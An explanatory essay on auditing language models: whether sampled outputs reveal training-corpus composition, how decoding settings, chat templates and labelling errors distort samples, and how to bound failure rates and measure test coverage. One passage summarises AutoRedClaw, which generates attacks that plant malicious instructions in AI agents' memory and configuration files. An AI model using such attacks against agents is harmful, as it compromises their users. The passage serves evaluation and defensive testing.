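# Can a language model's outputs stand in for its training data in an audit?

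## What an auditor samples and what the sample is meant to show

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing among them. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, the training corpus, which outside auditors seldom see. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as independently and systematically gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, then reporting the results to stakeholders. It distinguishes governance audits of the company, model audits before release, and application audits of finished products. Much of the evidence in a model audit is text that a model wrote, so the audit's value depends on what that text can represent.

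Auditors would have less need to sample model outputs if developers published what went into the training corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for corpus size, but only three met the criterion for composition by domain, and only two met the criterion for composition by language. None of the 27 open-weight releases, whose parameters anyone can download, met the domain criterion. Meta's report on Llama 1 listed the data sources and the proportion of each, but the reports on later Llama releases contain no equivalent list. OpenAI describes the corpus of its open-weight gpt-oss models as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on STEM, coding and general knowledge, but does not give the share of each subject.

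One approach is to treat a model's outputs as evidence of its training data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," and collected 16,000 continuations from each. Programming made up 27.1% of the GPT-OSS texts and mathematics 24.6%, while Llama's largest category was literature, at 9.1%. Kwon and Zou mainly wanted to characterise the models' behaviour, but they also draw tentative conclusions about training. Mathematics and programming rank among the top five categories in every model family, which they think may indicate a significant presence in the training data. They also suspect that Qwen's many multiple-choice questions come from exam material. In *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024)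 focus entirely on inferring training data, and propose estimating the proportions of a corpus from the proportions of generated text.

Auditors also have one model write the tests for another, as in Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that an auditor model turns a short instruction, or seed, into a scenario and converses with the target model (the model under audit), and a judge model then scores the transcript. The tool comes with more than 170 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 of them and mentions that the UK AI Security Institute has used the tool. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and connected Petri to Bloom, a second tool that tests a few chosen behaviours in depth.

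In both practices, a generator model writes the text that the auditor relies on, and when the auditor reads a model's own outputs, the generator is the target itself. But the text has to meet different requirements. Evidence about a corpus calls for a representative sample, in which each kind of content appears in about the same proportion as in the population. A test suite needs coverage, meaning that it includes a large share of a stated list of situations. A suite that matched the proportions of everyday use would be a poor safety test because it would contain hardly any dangerous requests.

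### Why a model's text might represent its corpus

A model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next in the corpus receive high probability. For a document with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training loss is

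loss(y) = −Σ log q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where q stands for the model's probabilities. Pretraining yields a base model, which does nothing except continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training, with example dialogues and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that score well.

Now let p be the distribution of documents in the corpus. The average loss over documents from p is

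L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus and does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. It is never negative and equals zero only when q = p, so that is where the loss is lowest.

A document's probability under the model is the product of its token probabilities. To sample a document, an auditor supplies only the start-of-text token (the marker that precedes each training document), draws every following token with exactly the probability the model gives it, and stops at the end marker. This is called sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, meaning that the draws are not restricted to the likeliest tokens. Each run gives one independent draw from q. If q = p, these are independent draws from the distribution of the corpus. If 4% of the corpus documents concern law, then about 4% of the generated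 ones will too, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 draws. Liang and colleagues use this procedure to generate text.

Even in this ideal case, the auditor recovers the corpus as training used it, with repeated sources counted as often as they were repeated. The auditor also estimates each source's share of documents, not of tokens. If a domain supplies 10% of the documents and each is ten times as long as a document from elsewhere, it supplies 53% of the tokens. An estimate from generated documents can therefore differ widely from a developer's token count even when both are correct.

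No real model satisfies q = p. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the optimal base model would need a prohibitive amount of training data. But an argument in their paper can support part of the same conclusion on weaker assumptions. Take a set A of documents, multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one. The slope of the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is q(A) − p(A). If the model puts too much probability on A, reducing s slightly lowers the loss, so training should make that correction. Kalai and colleagues apply this to sets defined by a probability threshold, but the algebra holds for any set, including "all documents about religion". A model could therefore get the share of religious text about right while getting the individual documents wrong, and an auditor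 of topics needs only the share.

This depends on whether the model can learn the adjustment. Because it writes one token at a time, to produce less religious text it would have to change the probabilities of its opening words according to how often each opening tends to lead to religious text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies this condition for answers grouped by meaning, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Its theory predicts that a model will be well calibrated when it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes any. A well-calibrated model would, for example, be right on 70% of the questions where 70% of its sampled answers agree. The paper reports more than 650 evaluations on four question-answering datasets, with 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all base models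 that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. These results make the mechanism plausible for categories of meaning, but they are only indirect evidence about topic shares in unprompted text, because the experiments compare a model's confidence with its accuracy and never compare its output with a corpus.

### Where the argument can break

Generated text matches the training text less closely as it gets longer. During training the model predicts each token from genuine text, but during generation it continues from its own slightly wrong text. Cao, Valiant and Liang measured the effect in models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025). The randomness of generated text rose with each step, while that of human text stayed level. Larger models were barely better on prose, where calibration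 error fell with model size to the power of about −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. They estimate that at an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reaches a matching worst-case result, in which even a small average prediction error guarantees little about long generations. An auditor therefore has some reason to trust the opening of a generated document more than its end.

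Post-training removes the premise, because the model is no longer trained to minimise its loss on the corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The base version and one tuned on example dialogues were fairly well calibrated, but the third, further tuned on preferences between answers, clearly was not. Kwon and Zou sampled assistants and reasoning models, so this affects how their results should be read. More than half of the GPT-OSS output was programming or mathematics, which is broadly consistent with OpenAI's description of the corpus. But post-training on mathematics and coding tasks could produce the same pattern, and an auditor cannot distinguish the two explanations from the outputs alone.

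A prompt also changes the population being sampled. If an auditor prompts a model with "This article presents," the sample comes from texts that follow such an opening, which are more likely to be expository prose than fiction or code. The chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns, has a stronger effect. When Kwon and Zou put their openings inside one, models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted, so they left the template out. They sampled at temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9. This top-p setting discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the sample differs from q in its rarer content even without other problems.

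The last step is labelling. People cannot sort 256,000 texts by hand, so Kwon and Zou had GPT-OSS-120B assign the categories. Another model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis with other labelling and embedding models. This agreement is much less reassuring for rare topics than for common ones. Suppose 1% of texts concern a topic, and a labeller catches 90% of them but also wrongly applies the label to 1% of the other texts. The labeller is right about 99% of the time, but the measured share is 1.9%, nearly double the true share.

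### Five distributions

Much confusion in audits comes from measuring one distribution and reporting the result as if it described another.

| Distribution | What it consists of | What an outside auditor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Documents, weighted as training used them | Usually a general description |
| Model | Every text the model could write, given a prompt and decoding settings | Individual draws; token probabilities if the weights are open |
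| Generated sample | The texts the auditor drew and kept | All of it |
| Test suite | The prompts or scenarios that people or a generator model wrote | All of it |
| Real use | The requests that people and programs send after release | Little, unless the provider shares records |

Kwon and Zou cut off the texts they drew at the point where repetition began, and excluded 9,682 texts (3.8% of the total) that the labeller had marked "unknown" or failed to label. Both steps are sensible, but they move the sample away from the model's distribution.

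The distribution of unprompted text also doesn't show how well a model performs when prompted. Law accounted for less than 0.2% of the GPT-OSS texts, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou point out that the model's results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than those of the others. An auditor would be mistaken to infer legal incompetence from the small share and write fewer legal tests as a result.

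*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. Average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 among the benchmark prompts, depending on the method, and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Kaur cautions that the queries represent ordinary traffic and that the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. Even without such measurements, a clean result on a test suite sets no upper limit on harm in use unless the auditor can justify an assumption that links the two, because harm may be concentrated in kinds of prompts that the suite almost never includes and real users send constantly.

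### Four claims and the evidence each needs

*Presence* is the claim that a model produces X. A single output establishes it, provided the auditor records the prompt and settings so that others can reproduce the output, and checks that the judge did not flag it by mistake. The sample does not need to be representative. Showing that X was in the corpus takes more evidence, because models compose statements that no document contains. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A generated birthday is therefore poor evidence that the corpus contained that date. A long, distinctive passage that matches an outside source word for word is far better evidence.

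*Proportion* is the claim that X makes up some percentage of the corpus, or of what the model writes. A claim about the model requires random draws under stated conditions and an estimate of the labeller's errors, and a claim about the corpus also requires every link above to hold. Sample size is rarely the weak point. With 16,000 independent texts, a share of 5% has a standard error below 0.2 percentage points, and generating ten times as many would not remove the effects of the prompt or the post-training. Kwon and Zou found consistent results when they split their prompts at random, which is evidence that the shares are stable under prompts of that kind, but not that they match the corpus.

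*Absence* is the claim that the model does not produce X, and the usual evidence is a run of tests in which X never appeared. If X occurs with probability r, the chance of n independent outputs without it is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − r) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, r ≈ 3/n. This upper 95% confidence limit on r is known as the rule of three. After a thousand outputs without X, the limit is about 0.3%. Medical statisticians have long used the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that observing zero events does not show that the risk is zero.

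Whether 0.3% is small depends on volume. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. By that calculation, a service with a million queries a day could have 3,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the thousand clean outputs. The same arithmetic applies to claims about a corpus. Even if a base model fits its corpus perfectly, a subject absent from a thousand generated documents could still make up 0.3% of the corpus's documents. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is three billion tokens if those documents are of average length.

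The limit also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. A thousand clean replies to English questions put no limit on the failure rate in Swahili, or on a failure that occurs only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The limit covers only failures that the judge would have recognised. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, asks how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the investigators studied and for how long. If an automated judge catches half of all failures, the limit after a thousand clean outputs doubles to 0.6%.

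Independence is the condition that audits most easily break. Prompts often come in families that share a template and differ only in details, and a model that handles one member well tends to handle the others well. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For a thousand prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The thousand prompts then carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1%. Kaur treats the limit calculated this way as a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for the reported figure. Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four problem cases among 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt. The card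 counts prompts, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter.

If a model fails at a rate of one in a thousand, Kaur calculates that an auditor needs 2,995 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. By the same standard, passing all 520 AdvBench prompts puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, which helps rule out common failures but provides very little evidence about rare ones.

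*Completeness* is the claim that the test suite covers everything the audit set out to test. No number of clean outputs can support this claim, because outputs contain no information about situations the suite leaves out. Supporting it requires a list of what the suite should cover, drawn up independently of the suite, and a count of how much of that list the tests cover. Without such a list, the figure of 170 seeds in Petri doesn't show what share of the intended subjects the suite covers. If the auditor asks the generator model for both the list and the tests, a subject that the model tends to leave out can be missing from both, and the suite can still score 100%.

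## Drawing text with as little steering as possible

To draw text from a model, an auditor must set some conditions, such as an opening and a rule for choosing each next token. The aim is to keep these conditions weak, vary them, and record them. Kwon and Zou did this with sixteen models in February 2026 and released all 256,000 texts, so their study is a good guide to how each choice affects the sample.

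Kwon and Zou sampled two GPT-OSS models, two from DeepSeek, five from Llama and seven from Qwen, with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. They used only models with downloadable weights because a company that serves a model over the internet may add hidden instructions or edit the output. An auditor of a closed model usually has to accept that risk, and often can't switch off the chat template either.

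### Opening words that name no subject

The weakest prompt is the start-of-text token alone, which suits a base model. For their assistants, Kwon and Zou wrote 36 short openings, six in each of six styles: conversational softeners ("Actually,"), step-by-step phrases ("Let's break this down."), declarations ("I want to talk about something."), rhetorical questions ("Shall we explore something?"), expository openings ("This article presents") and bare punctuation. None contains a name or a subject-specific word, or sets a task with a right answer. For each text, they picked one of the 36 uniformly at random.

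"Neutral" here means only that the opening names no subject, and some subjects are still more likely to follow than others. When Kwon and Zou separated the results by style, mathematics and programming ranked near the top when the opening was a softener, a step-by-step phrase or punctuation. Expository openings led more often to medicine and biology, which is unsurprising because "The findings demonstrate" reads like a research abstract. The random halves that gave consistent results had the same mix of styles, so the results are robust to the exact wording but not to the style.

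A topic's overall share is an average across styles, and the auditor chooses the weights. Suppose a topic makes up 30% of the texts after expository openings and 3% after each of the other five styles. Its overall share is 7.5% if the styles are weighted equally, but 16.5% if half the texts have expository openings. An auditor should report the share for each style as well as the average.

### The chat template

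Post-training pairs the template's markers with helpful replies to a user, which is why models often responded to the templated openings with a question. Without the template, the model continues the same words as the beginning of a document. Kwon and Zou also asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while answers without it also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

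Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured this effect in five post-trained models on nine tasks. In one test, they requested a random news item 1,024 times with the template and 1,024 times without it. The bare instruction produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated headlines were overwhelmingly about science. The template reduced diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless strings increased diversity only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it well below that of the bare instruction. With the template, the model's probabilities were already more concentrated at the first tokens of the reply, which strongly influence its subject.

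Other work supports this. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that conversation-style prompts gave less diverse output than plain completion prompts. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their outputs, gained 1–3% in accuracy by leaving out the chat template. This suggests that assistants and base models are easier to compare without it.

Even without the template, an assistant still behaves differently from a base model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found, using eight open prompts, that assistants tend to settle on fewer topics than base models. VentureBeat reported that a researcher could not get natural-looking text from gpt-oss-20b with clever prompts and retrained the model instead.

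An auditor should keep the chat template to describe what users receive, but leave it out to see the model's wider range. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI calls its chat format critical to getting the models' best capabilities, so few users see text drawn without it. If the budget allows both samples, the auditor should report them separately, because pooled results describe neither condition.

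### Temperature and top-p

Temperature rescales the probabilities before each draw. At temperature τ, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ), so settings below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the chosen threshold.

Suppose a model chooses its topic in a single draw, with shares of 60, 30, 9 and 1%. A temperature of 0.7 raises each share to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and divides the results by their sum, which gives new shares of about 69.4, 25.8, 4.6 and 0.2%. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the model drops the two smallest topics because the two largest already reach 90%.

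| Topic | Original share | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 67% |
| B | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| C | 9% | 4.6% | 0% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |

At temperature 0.7, topic D becomes five times rarer. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 1,500 texts instead of 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Under top-p 0.9, no number of texts would be enough, and an auditor who reported that the model never writes about D would be mistaking an effect of the sampling setting for a property of the model.

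A model generates a text by sampling hundreds of tokens and never samples a topic directly, so the effect of temperature or top-p on a topic depends on how the topic's probability is spread over tokens. Suppose 60% of texts begin with one word, which always leads to topic A, and the other 40% begin with forty different words, at 1% each, which all lead to topic B. Temperature 0.7 reduces the probability of each of those forty words separately, so B falls from 40% to 10%. If the model sampled topics directly, B would only fall to 36%. Top-p 0.9 keeps thirty of the forty words, which leaves B with a third of the texts.

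Later tokens complicate matters further. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, a and b, and texts two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6, and after a the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, both tokens are equally likely. Texts beginning with b make up 40% of the total, and temperature 0.5 reduces their share to 31%. Squaring the probability of each complete text and rescaling applies the same exponent but reduces their share to 21%, because the 40% is split between two texts of 20% each, while a single text beginning with a holds 54%.

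Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that applying temperature to each token differs in general from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Temperature applies an exponent to the total probability of all the texts that could follow a candidate token, while sharpening applies the exponent to each text's probability before adding them up. If a model chose its topic in one draw, an auditor could undo a temperature of 0.7 by raising the observed topic shares to the power 0.7 and rescaling. No such correction exists for text generated token by token, because the topic shares don't show which tokens led to each topic.

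The effect of top-p builds up over a text. If the rule cuts 3% of the probability at an average step, only about 5% of the 100-token texts that a model would write without it remain possible, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The model can still reach most topics, since a common word can lead to almost any of them. But it can lose a topic that depends on an unlikely word at a predictable point. In tests on the older model GPT-2 XL, *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that top-p cut heavily where the next token was fairly certain, as it is after "Barack Obama went to the White".

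Temperature 1 with no truncation is still the natural starting point for a representative sample, even though long texts drift. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the excess randomness but also lowered the probability the model gave to human-written text, so it covered human writing less well. If only the topic matters, an auditor can avoid this trade-off by keeping the temperature at 1 and labelling just the first few hundred tokens.

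Kwon and Zou kept temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.9 throughout, so top-p may partly explain some of the very small shares they report. Drawing a few thousand texts per model without truncation would test this with little compute.

Default settings can also mislead an auditor, because software often applies them unless they are overridden. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues sampled three models at their defaults, which were temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but temperature 1 for the two Qwen models. If an auditor compared the models at those defaults, some of the differences in their outputs would come from the settings.

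### How many texts, and how long

Kwon and Zou drew 16,000 texts from each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per text. The number of texts an auditor needs depends on the smallest topic share they want to estimate. For a standard error of one tenth of the share, they need about 1,900 independent texts if the topic makes up 5% of texts, and about 50,000 if it makes up 0.2%.

Texts with the same opening are not independent evidence about neutral openings in general. Each of the 36 openings produced about 444 of a model's 16,000 texts. If the correlation between texts with the same opening is as low as 0.01, the correction for families of related prompts divides 16,000 by 5.4, leaving the equivalent of about 2,900 independent texts. With 360 openings, the same 16,000 texts would be equivalent to about 11,200. Writing more openings is therefore a far better use of effort than drawing more texts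 from each.

The length limit can also distort a comparison. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a linguistic comparison of several models, capped texts at 2,048 tokens. The cap cut off the endings of 4–16% of GPT-5.4 Mini's texts, depending on the topic, but fewer than 0.5% of each other model's texts.

### Repetitive text

Models prompted without a template often fall into loops. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. By that rule, 6.8% of all texts were repetitive, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued until the token limit.

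Kwon and Zou cut these texts where the repetition begins. Discarding them would be simpler but could bias the topic shares. Suppose 10% of texts contain loops, and a topic makes up 20% of those but 5% of the full sample. Discarding the texts with loops would lower the topic's share to 3.3%.

Loop rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same length limit and the same definition of a loop. Repetition began, on average, after about 3,000 characters in DeepSeek's texts and after more than 6,000 in those from GPT-OSS and Qwen. Since 6,000 characters of English is well over a thousand tokens, a short limit would miss many of the loops. The ten-character minimum matters most for GPT-OSS, which mainly repeated formatting such as code-block marks. Its repeated phrases averaged 42 characters, compared with 250 for Qwen.

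Polite phrases like "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive texts, 26.9% of GPT-OSS's and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's, even though no user had asked for anything. The high rates for Qwen and GPT-OSS are probably a trace of assistant training that persisted without the template, although ordinary emails and web pages also contain such phrases.

Some loops contained personal information. Most of the social media links that Kwon and Zou checked were dead or invented, but one Llama text had Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. A DeepSeek loop was formatted as a saved chat, with a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt". The model may have memorised that record or made it up, and only a match with an outside source could show which.

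### Recording the choices

The record should let someone else draw the sample again. It should include the exact version of the model, the full text of any template or hidden instruction, and every opening exactly as entered, since a trailing space can change the tokens. It should also include the random seeds, the temperature, top-p and any other cut-off, even those left at their defaults.

The auditor can fill in some counts only after drawing the texts: how many came from each opening, how many reached the length limit, and how many the auditor shortened or removed, and under what rule. For reasoning models, the auditor should also record whether reasoning was on. *Beyond "AI Language"* used one fixed instruction for all models and topics and switched reasoning off in the one model where it applied.

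### What the sixteen models wrote

Kwon and Zou found 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, including law, cooking, archaeology and fashion. These categories made up 98.6% of the dataset, but the model families differed a great deal in emphasis.

| Family | Mathematics and programming | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
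| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Besides literature, Llama often wrote about psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). The families also differed within subjects. GPT-OSS's programming texts were mostly about algorithms, Llama's and Qwen's about Python, and DeepSeek's about Fortran. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the difficulty ratings in the last column, and the gaps between families were smaller when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating.

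Models within a family mostly resembled each other. Kwon and Zou measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are the topic distributions of two models and M is their average. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no topic in common. The two GPT-OSS models had a similarity of 0.94, and the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-235B had 0.93. The DeepSeek models were the exception and differed more.

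Kwon and Zou split the openings into random halves and compared the GPT-OSS texts from each half. The average similarity was 0.92, so the topics changed no more between the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models than between one set of openings and another. A classifier given the embedding of a single text named the right family 80.4% of the time but the right model only 49.6%. At this level of detail, a topic profile describes a family better than a particular release.

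### From topic shares to training data

These profiles may not show what is in each corpus. Kwon and Zou only suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect its training data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) makes this plausible, because the developers used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of training text, in formats that included textbooks and question-answering. But the report gives no figure for the share of exam questions, and post-training also included problems with checkable answers, so the cluster could come from either pretraining or post-training.

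The same doubt applies to GPT-OSS's technical texts, since OpenAI's model card lists coding, mathematics and science problems among the post-training material. The GPT-OSS sample that Kwon and Zou print under "programming" suggests that these texts may come from post-training. It is a set of working notes on what looks like an olympiad problem, in which the model compares methods and then lists an implementation plan. This is closer to the step-by-step reasoning that post-training rewards than to most published writing about code. One example can't settle the matter, but an auditor with the full dataset could count how many of the technical texts read like this.

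Small shares are no easier to interpret. Kwon and Zou don't infer from GPT-OSS's tiny share of legal texts that the model is weak at law. They argue that a legal question steers a model towards knowledge that a neutral opening rarely brings up. The argument is sound, but they support it by citing LegalBench, a 2023 benchmark paper that predates GPT-OSS by two years. The relation between the model's topic share and its legal ability is therefore best treated as untested. The low share is equally weak evidence about how much legal text the corpus held.

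Llama's outputs can be compared with a published breakdown of its training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reports that the training tokens were roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Mathematics, reasoning and code together made up about 42% of the corpus, but mathematics and programming made up less than 20% of the Llama family's outputs. An auditor who estimated the corpus from these outputs would have underestimated its technical share by more than half.

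The two figures measure slightly different things. Meta counted tokens, while Kwon and Zou counted texts, and "reasoning" covers more than mathematics. Meta's breakdown also applies to only some of the five Llama models in the study, which include later releases such as Llama 4 Maverick. Post-training may have shifted the topics, and the openings probably did too, because very few source-code files begin with "Actually," or "I want to talk about something."

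## Measuring the range of a sample or test suite

An auditor can describe the range of a sample or test suite by sorting the texts into a list of categories and counting how many categories appear, or by embedding the texts and finding which regions of the embedding space they reach. Either method can produce a single coverage figure, but two auditors can report very different figures for the same texts because the result depends heavily on their choices.

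### Counting categories

To measure coverage, the auditor chooses a list of categories and has a person or a model label each text. The auditor then decides how many texts a category needs to count as reached, and divides the number of categories reached by the total number on the list.

The level of detail in the topic list can greatly change the measured coverage. Suppose a list has 50 broad topics and a sample reaches 40 of them, which is 80% coverage. If the auditor splits each topic into 20 subtopics, the list has 1,000 entries. The same sample might reach 240 of those, which is 24% coverage.

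A finer list of topics also requires a larger sample. A generator that picked uniformly at random among 1,000 subtopics would cover only about 394 of them in 500 texts. If it picked among 50 broad topics instead, 500 texts would almost certainly cover them all. Before attributing low coverage to the generator, an auditor should calculate how many topics uniform random selection would cover in a sample of the same size.

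*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures range against a grid of 108 pairings, made by crossing nine kinds of harm, such as privacy leakage and destructive modification, with twelve attack strategies. The harms draw on public lists of security risks from OWASP and MITRE. The system generates security tests for AI agents that keep memory and configuration files between sessions. Li and colleagues write that an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings, so their system counts the cases collected for each pairing and steers the generator towards those with few. The first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 pairings in tests where the agent's files already held malicious instructions, and more than 65 in tests where the attack had to plant them. The released benchmark has 330 cases and covers 100 of the 108 pairings, or 93%.

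The figure is much lower on a finer grid. Li and colleagues also distinguish two attack stages and five kinds of stored file, and their benchmark has 30 cases for each of the ten combinations. Thirty cases can cover at most 30 of the 108 pairings, so the benchmark covers at most 28% of the full grid of 1,080 cells.

An empty cell in this grid is hard to interpret, because a case is counted only if the attack succeeds against a trial agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the cases and ran the trial agent, so a pairing could be missing because the model rarely wrote good cases for it or because the trial agent resisted them. The validation checks test whether an attack can run and be scored, so an auditor who reuses the design should read some of the cases to confirm that they fit their assigned pairings.

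The measured range also depends on how many texts a category needs to count as reached. Kwon and Zou set the minimum at 50 and counted 123 categories; a lower minimum would have raised the total. They also let the labelling model make up the category names, which is useful for exploring unfamiliar output but provides no fixed list for calculating the share of categories reached. A fixed list needs an extra category for texts that fit nowhere else, as in *MAxBench* (2026), which measures the diversity of model outputs. Otherwise the labeller has to force every text into a listed category, and the auditor can't see what the list lacks.

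### How evenly the texts are spread

Counting the categories reached ignores how many texts each one has. It is nevertheless common practice: *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that most papers of this kind name no measure and simply state the number of categories. The effective number of categories takes the proportions into account. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy,

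D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of texts in category i. If ten topics have 10% each, the entropy is ln 10 and D is 10. Now suppose one topic has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. The entropy is 0.91 × 0.094 + 9 × 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.50, and D is about 1.65. Both samples cover ten topics out of ten, but the second is about as diverse as a sample split evenly between fewer than two.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used the effective number to compare the range of factual claims that 27 systems make. They questioned each system on 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates per topic. A model then split the responses into about 70 million claims, and an algorithm grouped claims that implied each other. They preferred the effective number to entropy because its scale is easier to interpret. If every category splits in half, the effective number doubles,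 while entropy rises by 0.69 whatever its starting value.

Because entropy is logarithmic, it can make a narrow sample look broader than it is. Some studies, including *MAxBench*, divide entropy by its largest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1. With a list of 1,000 categories, a sample whose effective number is 100 scores 0.67, although it is only as diverse as a sample spread evenly over a tenth of the list.

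Some measures similar to the effective number give rare categories less weight. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) pairs the effective number with one of these, the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σpᵢ², which mainly reflects the largest categories. For the sample with one topic at 91%, this index is 1.21. An auditor who cares about rare topics should prefer the effective number, which is based on entropy, but even that can change little when a rare topic is lost. If one of the nine small topics disappeared and the largest grew to 92%, the effective number would fall only from 1.65 to about 1.56.

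Sample size also affects these comparisons. Wright and colleagues point out that a sample of a given size may capture nearly all the claims a narrow model produces but miss many of a broad model's rarer ones, which makes the two models look more alike than they are. They estimated how much of each model's distribution its sample covered, then cut every sample back to the lowest coverage among the models.

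Two suites can have the same effective number of topics and no topic in common, so the auditor should publish the count for each topic alongside any summary number. The counts don't always need to be even, since a safety team may have good reason to write fifty tests for a dangerous situation and two for a minor one.

### Correcting for labelling errors

All of these figures assume correct labels. Suppose a topic's true share is 1%, and a labeller catches 90% of the texts about it but also applies the label to 2% of all other texts. The observed share is

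0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%,

or about 2.9%.

If the auditor knows the two error rates, the calculation can run backwards. With r for the share of true cases the labeller catches and f for the share of other texts it wrongly labels,

true share = (observed share − f) / (r − f) = (2.88% − 2%) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade answers, estimating r and f from a calibration set that people have also labelled. It shows that this set can have a different mix of labels from the main sample, provided the model's error rates are the same in both. An auditor can therefore add examples of a rare topic to the calibration set to estimate r.

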